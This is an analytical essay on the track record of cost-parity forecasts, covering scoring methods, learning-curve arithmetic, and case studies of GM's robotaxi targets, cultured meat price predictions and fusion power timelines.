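# Cost-parity forecasts for new technologies: their track record and what it implies for AI

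## What is a cost-parity forecast, and how can it be scored?

A cost-parity forecast is a prediction of when a new technology will cost no more than the product or service it would replace. Companies present these forecasts to investors, and governments use them to judge how long a technology will need subsidies. Forecasters have made them for solar panels, fusion power, meat grown from animal cells, self-driving taxis and, more recently, AI as a replacement for human work.

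General Motors (GM) made a forecast of this kind on November 30, 2017. Its chief financial officer, Chuck Stevens, told investors that self-driving cars could cut the cost of ride services such as Uber from about $2.50 a mile to less than $1 by 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019* (2017). GM's president, Dan Ammann, expected to be ready for large-scale deployment in 2019, but GM achieved neither goal. In December 2024 GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding robotaxi work at Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary, citing growing competition and the time and resources still needed to scale the business. GM had by then invested $10 billion, according to remarks by its finance chief that S&P Global reported.

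### What counts as parity

Cost parity is the point at which a new technology costs no more than the established product or service it would replace, for the same use. But there is often more than one such product. A robotaxi at $2 a mile would have been cheaper than the typical Uber ride of 2017, but GM wanted a bigger market. GM estimated, according to WardsAuto, that ride services could compete for 20% of all vehicle miles traveled in the United States at $1 a mile, and for 75% below $1. In that larger market, robotaxis would have to compete with privately owned cars, which are much harder to beat on cost.

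For solar power, "grid parity" can refer to retail or wholesale electricity prices, to one location or another, and to average or peak hours. People who use the term often don't state which they mean, as *Experience Curves and Solar PV* (2012) points out. Cost figures also differ in how much of the product they cover. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) forecast the cost of solar modules but declined to forecast the cost of solar electricity, which also depends on sunshine, interest rates and local installation costs. Outsiders usually see a company's prices rather than its costs. Prices are an imperfect proxy for costs because they also reflect the state of the market, as Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021) observe in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?*.

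Several other milestones are easily confused with cost parity. A working demonstration usually comes first. *GM Wants to Bring an Uber-Like Self-Driving Car Service to Big Cities* (Jenkins, 2017) reported that journalists rode in GM's prototypes in San Francisco the same week as the 2017 forecast. A first sale shows only that someone bought the product. The first cultured meat on sale, a chicken nugget in a Singapore restaurant in 2020, lost money for its maker, according to *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (Dullaghan). Commercialization means sale to ordinary customers, rather than a demonstration or a sale at a loss. Even a product that sells at a profit can be far from parity, because some buyers will pay extra for something the rival product cannot do. Solar panels, for example, powered remote sites long before they could compete with power stations.

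The International Energy Agency (IEA) grades energy technologies on an eleven-step scale of readiness, with separate steps for a pre-commercial demonstration, a first commercial plant, ordinary commercial operation and integration at scale. A technology can reach the first commercial plant while still costing several times as much as its rival. Mass adoption may come later still, and the IEA has described a mismatch between how fast developers produce new energy technologies and the ability of companies and households to deploy them. A forecast can therefore be right about one milestone and wrong about the next. GM, for example, could have put its cars on the road in 2019 and still missed its target of a dollar a mile.

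### From a learning curve to a date

The most prominent way to project the cost of a low-carbon technology, according to Gambhir and colleagues, is the learning curve, also called Wright's law after a 1936 study of airplane manufacture. Unit cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production doubles:

c(x) = c₀ (x/x₀)^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production (all units made so far, by anyone), c₀ is the cost when cumulative production was x₀, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the share by which cost falls per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). At a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32 and cost halves after about 3.1 doublings, when cumulative production has grown 8.6-fold. A tenfold fall in cost takes 10.3 doublings, which bring cumulative production to nearly 1,300 times its starting level.

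The equation does not include time. IEA's *Experience Curves for Energy Technology Policy* (2000) illustrates this with solar modules, which then had to fall to about 50 cents per watt to break even with fossil fuels. At a 20% learning rate, the industry would reach that level after making about 200 gigawatts of modules. That would happen around 2025 if the market kept growing at its historical 15% a year, or around 2015 if it grew twice as fast. The data also fitted learning rates of 18% and 22%, which would require 600 and 150 gigawatts respectively.

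To get a date, the forecaster must also make an assumption about production. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, show that if cumulative production grows at a steady rate, cost falls by a steady percentage each year. With a 20% learning rate, cost falls by 10.6% a year if cumulative production doubles every two years, and by 7.2% if it doubles every three. The learning rate is itself a rather fragile estimate. Nemet (2009), in *Interim monitoring of cost dynamics for publicly supported energy technologies*, found that estimates of the subsidies needed to bring solar and wind power to their targets were sensitive to the years of data used to fit the curve.

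Suppose, then, that a new product costs R times as much as its rival, that its cost falls by a share g each year, and that the rival's cost stays where it is. After t years the ratio between the two costs is R(1 − g)^t. Parity comes when this ratio equals 1, and taking logarithms gives the date:

t = ln R / −ln(1 − g)

If the rival also gets cheaper, by a share h each year, the denominator shrinks to ln(1 − h) − ln(1 − g). For a product that initially costs ten times as much as its rival, the results are as follows.

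| Yearly fall in the new product's cost | Years to parity, rival's cost constant | Years to parity, rival's cost falling 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | never |
| 10% | 22 | 43 |
| 15% | 14 | 21 |
| 20% | 10 | 13 |

Small errors in the rate thus move the date by many years. Errors in the starting gap move it less. A forecaster who assumes a tenfold gap when it is twentyfold will be about four years out at 15% a year, whereas one who expects 15% and gets 10% will be nearly eight years out. A forecaster who ignores the rival's improvement will predict parity between six and seven years too early at the 15% rate, and more than twenty years too early at 10%.

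Even if a forecast uses the right rate of cost decline, parity could come well before or after the predicted date. Farmer and Lafond give an example in which solar modules start at three times the cost of a rival with no trend in its cost, and get about 10% cheaper each year. The two costs cross after about 11 years. But costs vary randomly around their trend, so the chance of parity at 11 years is only one half. Putting 20 years into their equation and holding the rival's cost constant gives a chance of a little under 80%.

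### Scoring a set of forecasts

The simplest score is the share of correct forecasts among those whose date has passed or whose event has happened. This requires a rule for what counts as the event and how close to the forecast date it must occur. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, describe several such rules. A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues accepted a forecast if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast horizon, which is the time between making the forecast and the forecast date. A ten-year forecast may then miss by three years, and a two-year forecast by about seven months. Another study asked whether the technology had reached 30% adoption in industrialized countries. Kott and Perconti accepted a fully tested prototype, an offer for sale or experimental use in any technologically developed country,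 and they gave partial credit. Their rule is sensible for weapons, but a technology could meet it while costing a hundred times as much as the equipment it would replace.

The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. If forecasters were merely bad at a hard job, we would expect some dates to be too early and others too late, so chance is a poor explanation if nearly all are too early. Counting the early and late dates is safer than averaging the errors in years. Suppose a forecaster facing the same tenfold gap expects cost to fall 15% a year, and is as likely to be five points too high as five points too low. Parity then comes either four years before the forecast date or eight years after it, so the average error looks like optimism even though the forecaster had no bias about the rate. Where the event still hasn't happened, as with GM's forecast of a dollar a mile, we know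 only the minimum error.

Slip is how far the forecast date moves back between one forecast and the next, and it can be measured before anyone knows the outcome. If a forecast is accurate, the time left until parity shrinks by one year each year. Someone who in 2015 correctly expects parity in 2025 should in 2020 expect it in five years. If the 2020 forecast is 2030 instead, the date has slipped five years in five, and parity is still forecast to be ten years away. Slip is evidence that the later forecaster thought the earlier date was wrong, but not that the later date is right. A date that never moves can also be wrong. The forecasts must be comparable too, so the gap between one company's date for a first sale and another's date for parity doesn't count as slip.

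The scores would be more informative if forecasts came with probabilities and a baseline, but both are usually missing. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for track records of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that forecasters rarely attached a probability to them. Without probabilities, we can't tell whether someone whose predictions came true half the time was well calibrated (50% sure of each) or overconfident (90% sure). There was also usually no baseline, such as a plain extrapolation of the existing trend, to show how difficult the forecasts were.

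### How scores mislead

Vague wording can make a forecast impossible to score. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but no one can tell what would have counted as reliable. "Competitive" and "commercially viable" are just as unclear in cost forecasts. GM was more precise than most, but its target was "well under" $1 in Jenkins's account and below $1 in Insurance Journal's. Stevens also spoke of cutting the cost of ride services by 40%, which would lower it from $2.50 to $1.50, still above $1. GM expected the cost of a long-range laser sensor to drop from $20,000 to $300 but gave no year, so that forecast can never be proved wrong. Similarly, a claim that a product is "at least" three years away stays true however late the product arrives. Dullaghan scored three such claims about cultured meat as correct on a literal reading.

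Forecasts whose dates have not arrived create a subtler distortion. Suppose ten people in 2020 predict when a product will reach parity, one choosing 2022, the next 2024, and so on up to 2040, and parity comes in 2031. Their forecasts were right on average, with five dates too early and five too late. But anyone who scores them at the end of 2026 will find three resolved forecasts, all too optimistic, because the most optimistic forecasts come due first. Until the event happens, a forecast of its date can only fail by being too early, so a finding that every miss so far was optimistic is hard to interpret without the number and dates of the forecasts still open.

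Many forecasts are also conditional, and people drop the conditions when they repeat them. Ammann introduced the date of 2019 with the words "If we continue on our current rate of change". A techno-economic analysis is an engineering estimate of what a product would cost if stated technical assumptions held, so all of it is conditional, as is any date from a learning curve. Kott and Perconti deliberately removed the caveats. If an author had written that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress in research, they scored the claim that it would be available by then. This makes forecasts easier to score but is harsher on forecasters. Excusing every forecast whose condition failed would leave hardly any to score. It seems better to ask separately whether the condition held and, where it did, whether the forecast came true. Lafond and colleagues in effect test only the second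 part, since they assume that future production is known. Someone who uses a learning curve to pick a year also has to guess production, and should expect larger errors than theirs.

A track record also depends on how its forecasts were selected. Muehlhauser notes that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on anecdotes, with people who think it feasible citing prescient forecasts and skeptics citing embarrassing ones. GM's robotaxi forecast is one of the embarrassing ones, and on its own it is evidence only about GM. Larger collections can also be unrepresentative. Dullaghan warns that the cultured meat predictions are probably not a representative sample. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave the same warning when it published the accuracy of its own staff's predictions, and added that the people who made the predictions had typically scored them as well. Kott and Perconti reduced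 this problem by searching for publications from 1990 to 2000 that looked ahead to 2020, whether or not their forecasts had proved accurate. They still had to discard forecasts too vague to judge, and forecasters who make definite predictions may not be typical of the rest.

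## When was cultured meat supposed to match the price of meat?

Cultured meat, which companies in the field now call cultivated meat, is animal cells grown in tanks instead of in animals. A symposium in 2008 reportedly expected products within five to ten years at prices competitive with European beef. Mark Post of Maastricht University presented the first burger in 2013, after two years of work and at a cost of €250,000, according to The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026). The first sale came in 2020, at a loss, and ordinary meat is still cheaper.

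### How producers make it and what costs money

A producer takes cells from a live animal and multiplies them in a series of increasingly large stirred steel tanks called bioreactors. *Scale-up economics for cultured meat* (Humbird, 2021) describes a final tank of 20,000 liters that yields two to three metric tons of wet cells per batch. The producer can turn the cells into nuggets or mince, perhaps with plant protein mixed in. Steak is harder to make because the cells have to grow on an edible scaffold.

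The cells feed on a growth medium, a solution of sugar, amino acids, vitamins, minerals and growth factors (proteins that make cells multiply). Sugar adds only about 24 cents to the cost of a kilogram of cells. Amino acids pure enough for cell culture are much more expensive, partly because manufacturers make some of them only in small quantities for the drug industry. Growth factors cost even more per gram, but a tank needs very little of them.

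Cell density, the weight of cells in each liter, determines how much meat a tank can produce. Animal cells give off ammonia and lactate, which slow their growth. They also lack a rigid wall, so vigorous stirring or bubbling can kill them. Humbird calculated that ordinary cells would reach only 7 grams per liter before ammonia stopped their growth, while cells with a much more efficient metabolism could reach 110. In tanks above 20,000 liters, carbon dioxide builds up and lowers the achievable density. The cells double only about once a day, far more slowly than bacteria, so producers need sterile equipment to keep microbes from taking over a batch.

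Humbird estimated a production cost of $37 per kilogram for a plant making 6,800 metric tons a year. Of this, $19 was for amino acids and other bulk nutrients, $12 for tanks, buildings and other capital, $3 for growth factors, and $3 for labor, power and filters.

### What forecasters had predicted by 2021

In 2021, four journalists writing in Mother Jones magazine compiled 186 public predictions about cultured meat, mainly by companies and a handful of researchers. Dullaghan, of the research organization Rethink Priorities, added 11 that Animal Charity Evaluators had collected and 76 found during another project. Of these 273 predictions, 84 had resolved, 9 correctly and 75 incorrectly. Another 40 were due by the end of that year and looked likely to fail.

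Most of the resolved predictions, 65 of them, were about when cultured meat would go on sale, and 56 of those were too early. Only four of the nine correct predictions are clear successes, and all four were made within about five years of the sale. Of the other five, three are the claims that a product was "at least" some years away. Eat Just, the maker of the Singapore nugget, made the fourth in the week of its own launch. The fifth is Post's 2014 prediction that a "commercially viable" product was achievable within seven years, and counting it as correct is generous because the nugget lost money.

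Only 28 predictions concerned price parity. Three had resolved, all of them wrongly, and most of the other 25 named a year between 2024 and 2031. Dullaghan also counted 20 failed predictions about mass production or other kinds of meat. (The three groups of failures add up to 79, four more than the total, so some may overlap.)

Dullaghan did not search systematically, many predictions were too vague to score with confidence, and few came with probabilities. Dullaghan did not think other readings of the wording would change the result by an order of magnitude. That seems right for the forecasts of a first sale, since all 56 errors were in the same direction. It was less certain for the parity forecasts in 2021, when 25 of the 28 were still open and the three failures could simply have been the most optimistic of the group.

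### How the parity dates turned out

More of those dates have now passed. In 2017, Animal Charity Evaluators published a list of predictions, several of which give specific years.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Symposium, 2008 | On sale at prices competitive with European beef by 2013–2018 | Wrong |
| Mark Post, 2015 | Cost-competitive ground meat by 2022–2025, if production scaled up | Wrong, though production did not scale up |
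| Bruce Friedrich, advocate, 2016 | Competitive with organic grass-fed beef by 2019–2021 | Wrong |
| Bruce Friedrich, 2016 | Competitive with conventional meat by about 2026 | Very likely wrong |
| Peter Verstrate of Mosa Meat, 2016 | A premium product by 2021 | Right |
| Peter Verstrate, 2016 | Cost-competitive products by 2026 | Very likely wrong |
| Mark Post, 2017 | In supermarkets by about 2024, for less than £10 a burger | Wrong |

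The 2008 forecast was that cultured meat would reach price parity in five to ten years. Eight years later, Friedrich predicted it would take about ten more. These were different forecasters, but the expected wait had not shortened.

The strongest evidence that cultured meat has reached parity is a chicken product that Upside Foods, a Californian company, launched on November 17, 2026. Upside sells it to restaurants and canteens "at prices comparable to premium organic chicken", its chief executive told Ataman (2026), in *Cultivated meat company Upside Foods reaches commercial-scale launch*. Dishes cost $12 to $19, according to VegNews' *You Can Now Order $19 Lab-Grown Korean Fried Chicken Starting This Week*. This is far cheaper than a €250,000 burger, but it is not cost parity. The price may be below Upside's costs, with investors covering the difference. Premium organic chicken is also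 much more expensive than ordinary chicken. And because the product contains soy protein, pea fiber and olive oil, its price is weak evidence about the cost of the cells.

A lenient scorer could count the launch as a success for Friedrich's forecast of parity with an organic product, but five years after the last date in that forecast. Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where the public makes probabilistic predictions, have held up better. In 2021, Dullaghan took them to imply that a product with at least 20% cultured meat would sell for $3 per 100 grams or less sometime between 2022 and 2027. Upside's chicken could meet that test if it contains enough cultured cells.

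Output is still tiny. Upside says its factory can make more than a million pounds of its product a year, or about 450 metric tons. That figure includes the plant ingredients, and Fox (2026), in *Cultivated chicken moves closer to mass production*, points out that it is capacity, not verified output. Singapore authorized sales of cultured meat in 2020 and the United States did in 2023, but Florida and Texas have since banned it, and the European Union has not approved it.

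Investors have meanwhile pulled back. Several large cultured meat companies have closed for lack of funding, according to *Will cultivated meat soon compete on price?* (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026). *Upside Foods eyes factory of defunct cultivated-protein peer Believer Meats* (Harvey, 2026) reports that Upside has considered buying the factory of Believer Meats, which failed. The parity forecasts for 2024 and 2025 were wrong, and those for 2026 have less than a month left. Forecasts for 2027 to 2031 are still open.

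### Two estimates of what it could cost

The two best-known techno-economic analyses both date from 2021 and reached very different results. Humbird's, which Open Philanthropy funded, is the pessimistic one. The other, *TEA of cultivated meat* (Vergeer, Sinke and Odegard, 2021), modeled a plant operating in 2030. CE Delft, a Dutch consultancy, produced it for the Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to meat. More than sixteen companies and institutes supplied data, including several makers of cultured meat.

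| | Humbird | Vergeer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plant output per year | 6,800 metric tons | 10,000 metric tons |
| Main equipment | 24 tanks of 20,000 liters | 130 tanks of 10,000 liters and 430 perfusion reactors of 2,000 liters |
| Hygiene | Clean rooms | Food grade, without clean rooms |
| Return on investment | 7.5% a year over ten years | In the cheapest scenarios, far below commercial practice |
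| Cost per kilogram | $37, or $22 with cheap nutrients | From $22,421 down to $6.43 in eight scenarios |

Humbird's "cheap nutrients" are a soybean hydrolysate, which is soy protein that enzymes have broken down into amino acids. Using it instead of purified amino acids saves almost $16 per kilogram. But in 2021 no hydrolysate could serve as a complete medium, and Humbird called its price and suitability somewhat speculative. Humbird also calculated the cost of meat from a perfusion plant, in which fresh medium flows continuously through the tanks and carries waste away. The meat came to $51 per kilogram because the equipment is expensive, even though cells grow more densely.

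Humbird set the threshold for affordability at $25 a kilogram, because cells that cost that much to grow would sell for $50 or more in a supermarket. That is the price of a premium cut, for a product more like a nugget. Only the $22 version falls below the threshold, and the threshold is lenient. The consultancy Arthur D Little puts rough parity at under €10 a kilogram, according to Bambridge-Sutton, and beef cost €7.6 in February 2026. Even if all nutrients were free, $15 of Humbird's $37 would remain, so cheaper medium alone can't bring this design to parity with beef. The plant would also have to cost less or produce more from the same tanks.

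Vergeer and colleagues reached $6.43 by assuming that nearly every cost would fall at once. Growth factors and other proteins would become far cheaper, reactors would cost less, and investors would accept much lower returns than usual. An expert interviewed in FoodNavigator-USA's *When will cell-cultured meat reach price parity with conventional meat?* (2021) said that, to his knowledge, perfusion reactors as large as those in the model did not yet exist. In November 2021 Vergeer and colleagues removed a scenario with a higher cell density after finding that such a density was physically impossible with larger cells. They also raised the price of hydrolysate because they had used the price of agricultural grade for a process that assumed food grade.

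By then, the trade publication Just Food had reported the study's original lowest figure, writing that the cost of cultured meat made at scale could drop to $5.66 per kilogram by 2030. The year was an assumption about when the plant would run, though readers could easily take it for a forecast. The study gave no probability that anyone would build the plant or that investors would accept the returns.

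### A forecast of how much people will buy

Dullaghan and a colleague, Linch Zhang, asked forecasters mainly about how much cultured meat would be sold, because restaurant prices are a poor sign of whether a product is competitive. For Rethink Priorities' *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050*, they paid five highly ranked Metaculus forecasters and one cultured meat scientist to spend 15 hours each on the questions in late 2021. Products counted only if more than 51% of their meat was cultured cells, and all the forecasts assumed that no transformative AI would arrive first. The panel members did not see one another's answers.

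| Sales in any 12 months above | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 metric tons | 15% | 22% | 46% |
| 1 million | 3% | 9% | 31% |
| 10 million | not asked | 3% | 18% |
| 50 million | not asked | not asked | 9% |

The panel gave a 54% chance that sales of cultured meat would stay below 100,000 metric tons a year through 2051. A hundred thousand metric tons is about 0.02% of the meat and seafood the world now produces, and close to what American makers of plant-based meat produced in 2020. The panel gave a 6% chance that companies would sell 100,000 metric tons by 2031 at under $10 a kilogram.

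Consultancies such as McKinsey and AT Kearney had projected far larger volumes, without publishing their calculations. The panel's highest and lowest answers to the volume questions were on average 48 percentage points apart. One forecaster thought sales of 100,000 metric tons by 2051 were 92% likely unless the technology proved as hard as nuclear fusion. Another thought engineers would struggle to beat the animal by imitating it, because it is already a "pretty well-optimized bioreactor". Optimists cited solar panels as a precedent, while pessimists cited biofuels and genetically modified crops. Several panel members relied heavily on Humbird's analysis, so their forecasts are not independent of it.

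The Unjournal, an organization that commissions public reviews of research, had a forecaster and a cell biologist evaluate the exercise in 2025. Both thought it was probably too pessimistic. The forecaster noted that six people are a small sample, that they had no chance to discuss their answers, and that a table they were given overstated the price of one growth factor a thousandfold. One of the organizers replied that the price looked like a typo and might have had a small influence.

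The method of averaging also affected the forecasts. Dullaghan and Zhang took the geometric mean of the odds, which usually gave lower figures here than a simple average would. For example, if one person says 5% and another says 50%, the simple average is 27.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 19%. This method is respectable, and the evaluator accepted it. But two panel members had put the chance of 50 million metric tons above 40%, which the combined figure of 9% doesn't show.

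Both evaluators also objected to the choice of product, because companies might first profit from luxury foods, or from blends with less than half cultured meat, and then use the money and experience to lower costs. Upside's blend suggests that the evaluators were right about the likely route, but this blend may not count towards the panel's totals, and blends replace less meat per kilogram sold.

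### Have the pessimists erred as well?

The forecaster at the Unjournal argued that techno-economic analyses are scenarios, not predictions, and that Dullaghan and Zhang had blurred the difference. The point is fair, and it applies to CE Delft's $5.66 as much as to Humbird's $37. But evidence can test Humbird's general conclusion that affordable cultured meat requires both better cell metabolism and cheap hydrolysates, and that even the two together are not sufficient.

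Supporters of cultured meat think Humbird overestimated the cost of the inputs. The Good Food Institute's *Preliminary review of technical assumptions within the Humbird analysis* cites early data from a supplier, Nutreco, suggesting that food-grade amino acids work as well as pharmaceutical-grade ones. It also argues that growth factors will be cheaper than Humbird assumed. The first point matters much more, since growth factors make up only $3 of the $37. Medium has become cheaper, and Arthur D Little reports costs falling towards €0.20 a liter.

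Some companies now claim total costs below Humbird's best case. The biologist at the Unjournal pointed to figures under $20 per kilogram from Aleph Farms and from a 2024 study linked to Believer Meats. These figures call for caution because the companies have an interest in low numbers and have not released all the data. In 2021, Believer, then called Future Meat, claimed a cost of $17 per kilogram, but the figure may have been closer to $30 once buildings, equipment and labor were included.

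Mosa Meat says it has cut costs 100,000-fold since the first burger. In *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, Friedrich (2026) calculates that this comes to about €8 a pound. That is nearly €18 a kilogram, more than twice the price of beef. Wildtype, which makes salmon, reports costs under $10 a pound, but that figure covers only inputs. An industry adviser told Friedrich that five companies could reach parity with their present cells and medium "if produced in commercial-scale facilities". None of them has such a facility, and raising the money to build one is the industry's main difficulty.

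If these claims are even roughly right, Humbird was too pessimistic about nutrients. Zhang wrote in October 2021 that credible evidence of costs below $100 a kilogram within about three years would count moderately against Humbird's model, and several companies now claim much lower costs than that. The panel also seems to have underestimated the field's growth. It gave about even odds of more than 250 cultured meat researchers in 2036, and the biologist believed the number had passed 250 by 2025. But Dullaghan asked for a public demonstration of batches above 1,000 metric tons within two years, and nobody had provided one by 2025.

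Pessimistic forecasts of when cultured meat would match the price of meat have been fairly accurate so far. In 2015 an experienced tissue engineer told the charity evaluator GiveWell that cost-competitive cultured meat was unlikely within 10 to 15 years without a major breakthrough. In 2017 Animal Charity Evaluators took the industry's own dates and adjusted them for the incentive to sound optimistic. It estimated a 20% chance that most of the main kinds of ground meat would have a cost-competitive cultured version within ten years, and a 55% chance within twenty. With one year of the ten left, the 20% estimate looks about right or even a little high.

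The panel's forecasts for 2051 can't be confirmed for another 25 years, although they could fail sooner. If Upside actually produced its claimed capacity of 450 metric tons and all of it counted, production would still have to nearly triple every year to pass 100,000 metric tons in 2031. The Unjournal's forecaster also expected the industry to miss that target. Reaching it by 2051 would take growth of about 24% a year, which is fast for a food but much less demanding. The forecaster thought the panel's 46% for 2051 was far too low, and if the pessimists are seriously wrong, they are more likely to be wrong about 2051 than about the 2020s.

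## Why has fusion power kept missing its dates?

Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen. The United States began funding research on fusion power in 1951. By the 1970s physicists were joking that a reactor was "always just 20 years away", according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Many serious forecasts have been almost as vague as the joke about what the reactor would have to do.

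### Four milestones

Fusion in a reactor requires temperatures of around 100 million degrees Celsius, at which the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. The machine has to hold the plasma together long enough for the reactions to release at least as much energy as was used to heat it. A tokamak, the leading design, holds the plasma with magnets around a doughnut-shaped chamber. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California instead fires lasers at a pellet of fuel.

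The gain, Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy that went into the fuel. When Q is above 1, the fuel releases more energy than it received. NIF is the only machine that has achieved this, as Shankland (2026) acknowledges in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, written for a company that hopes to be next. In December 2022, NIF's lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules of electricity to deliver the 2.05.

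Net electricity is therefore a separate milestone. Suppose that a share e of the energy survives the trip from electricity to plasma and back to electricity. The plasma returns Q + 1 units of energy for each unit put in, so the plant breaks even when e(Q + 1) = 1, or

Q = 1/e − 1

Q is the ratio of the energy fusion releases to the energy used to heat the plasma. If the heating system is 50% efficient and the turbine 40%, their combined efficiency is 20%, and Q must exceed 4 for the plant to produce more electricity than its heating system uses. Powering the pumps and cooling would require a higher Q. If the combined efficiency were 85%, the plant could power its heating system with a Q of only about 0.18.

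| Milestone | Date in the main US plan of 1976 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Net energy from the fuel | Mid- to late 1980s, in a test reactor | NIF, 2022; no tokamak yet |
| Net electricity from a plant | Early 1990s | Not achieved |
| Demonstration plant on the grid | 1998 | Not achieved |
| Competitive electricity | No date for commercial plants | Not achieved |

Only the last of these is cost parity. Most fusion forecasts concern the other three, so even if they are accurate, we can learn little from them about when fusion will be cheap. Parity also depends on how quickly costs fall after the first plant, and researchers who estimated this learning rate in 2026 had no fusion plants to measure.

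### The plan of 1976

The best-known set of fusion dates comes from the US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). The plan laid out five levels of funding, called Logics, and the date by which each might produce a demonstration plant.

| Funding level | Demonstration plant | Cost from 1978 until it opens, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
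| I. Level-of-effort research | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II. Moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The typical figure of $15 billion is about $75 billion in today's money. Between levels II and IV, faster schedules were slightly cheaper because the government would pay for laboratories and staff over fewer years. Level V cost more because it called for building many more machines in parallel.

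The planners treated level III as their reference case. A tokamak then under construction at Princeton, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), would start in 1981. An ignition test reactor would follow, then an experimental reactor that made net electricity, then the demonstration plant. The dates depended on physics as well as money. With the same aggressive funding, the demonstration plant could open in 1995 if early results were good, but not until 2005 if they were disappointing. If the physics turned out poor, the planners would reassess, and they gave no date for that case.

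Stephen Dean describes what happened next in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004). Dean chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan and later worked for Fusion Power Associates, so he is an interested party. In October 1980 President Carter signed an act calling for a 20-year, $20 billion effort and a demonstration plant around 2000. The energy crisis was ending, Ronald Reagan took office three months later, and the government never carried out the act. The United States built no major machine in the planned sequence after TFTR.

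In 1990 an expert panel proposed 2025 for the demonstration plant, assuming the yearly budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. Congress instead cut it from $365 million in 1995 to $225 million in 1997. In 1978 dollars, adjusted for consumer prices, the 1995 budget was about $155 million, compared with $1,041 million in the aggressive plan, and the 1997 budget was about $90 million, compared with $703 million. Congress also had TFTR shut down and told the Department of Energy to focus on the underlying science, and the program no longer had a target date.

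Over 14 years, the official American date slipped by 27 years, from 1998 to 2025, and then disappeared. A 2021 report for the Department of Energy set a new target of 2040 for a pilot plant, according to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*.

### Does the lack of money excuse the forecast?

Supporters of fusion often blame the missed dates on funding. One expert in Gizmodo's *Why is fusion energy always 10 years away* expects progress "in proportion to resources and funding". On this view, the 1976 plan was a correct conditional forecast. ERDA warned that a practical fusion system might never be built with low funding. The government chose low funding, and nobody has built a practical system.

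This defense is partly right. The planners said plainly that others would decide the funding, and anyone who quotes them as promising fusion by 2000 leaves out that condition. But ERDA earns little credit for warning that fusion might never happen, because such a warning cannot turn out wrong. ERDA also made a testable claim, that about $15 billion would pay for a demonstration plant by 1998. No government spent the money on that schedule, so the claim was never tested. Underfunding therefore excuses the missed date but does not show that the engineers' optimism was justified.

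Dean makes a similar claim about the Compact Ignition Tokamak, a smaller machine that the 1990 panel wanted and the government never built. Dean thinks that with it, magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition by 2004. That may be true, but as evidence it has the same weakness.

A few parts of the plan can be checked against what happened. The government did fund TFTR, which first ran in December 1982, about a year and a half late. Researchers did not run it on a deuterium-tritium mixture until 1993. It then produced more than 10 megawatts of fusion power, roughly a quarter of the heating power that went in. Dean writes that TFTR and its European and Japanese counterparts achieved conditions "approximating" breakeven, which is generous. Budget cuts probably explain some of the delay, so TFTR is an imperfect test of the planners' technical judgment, but nothing in its record suggests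 they were too cautious.

ERDA's cost estimates look worse. It allowed $400 million for an ignition test reactor, $800 million for an experimental power reactor and $1.2 billion for the demonstration plant, or about $2 billion, $4 billion and $6 billion in today's money. The closest equivalent to the test reactor is ITER, an international tokamak under construction in southern France. Feore (2026) reports in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* that Europe's contribution to ITER alone will cost an estimated €25.8 billion. That is several times ERDA's allowance for a complete demonstration plant. The comparison is rough, because ITER's members divide the manufacturing among themselves, which adds cost, and the European figure may cover more than construction. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that $15 billion would have bought less than the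 planners expected.

The funding defense also has a practical problem. A utility or a government that wants to know when fusion will arrive needs a date based on likely funding rather than an ideal budget, so a forecaster has to predict the funding too. In 1976 high oil prices made generous funding look plausible, but the plan depended on it lasting for more than twenty years.

### What researchers expected from 1985 to 2022

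In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (2023), Takeda, Keeley and Managi tested the old joke that fusion is always decades away. They collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that forecast when fusion would arrive, and separated forecasts for a first plant on the grid from those for a commercial plant. They estimated that the first plant was expected to be 19.3 years away thirty years before the study, 28.3 years away twenty years before, 27.8 years away ten years before, and 17.8 years away at the time of the study.

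Takeda and colleagues fitted a curve to statements about a first fusion plant. On that curve, the plant was 19 years away in 1992, 28 in 2002, 28 in 2012 and 18 in 2022, so the implied dates are 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. The expected date became 29 years later between 1992 and 2012, then stayed the same through 2022. They see this as progress that has been accelerating since the 2010s.

They also fitted straight lines to the expected wait over time. If the expected date had never moved, the slope would have been −1. Instead it was −0.25 for first power and −0.43 for commercial plants. (One sentence of the article swaps these two figures, but the table and the next sentence give them this way round, which is evidently correct.) The expected wait for first power therefore fell by only 2.5 years per decade, so the expected date slipped by 7.5 years. For commercial plants, the wait fell by 4.3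 years per decade and the date slipped by 5.7.

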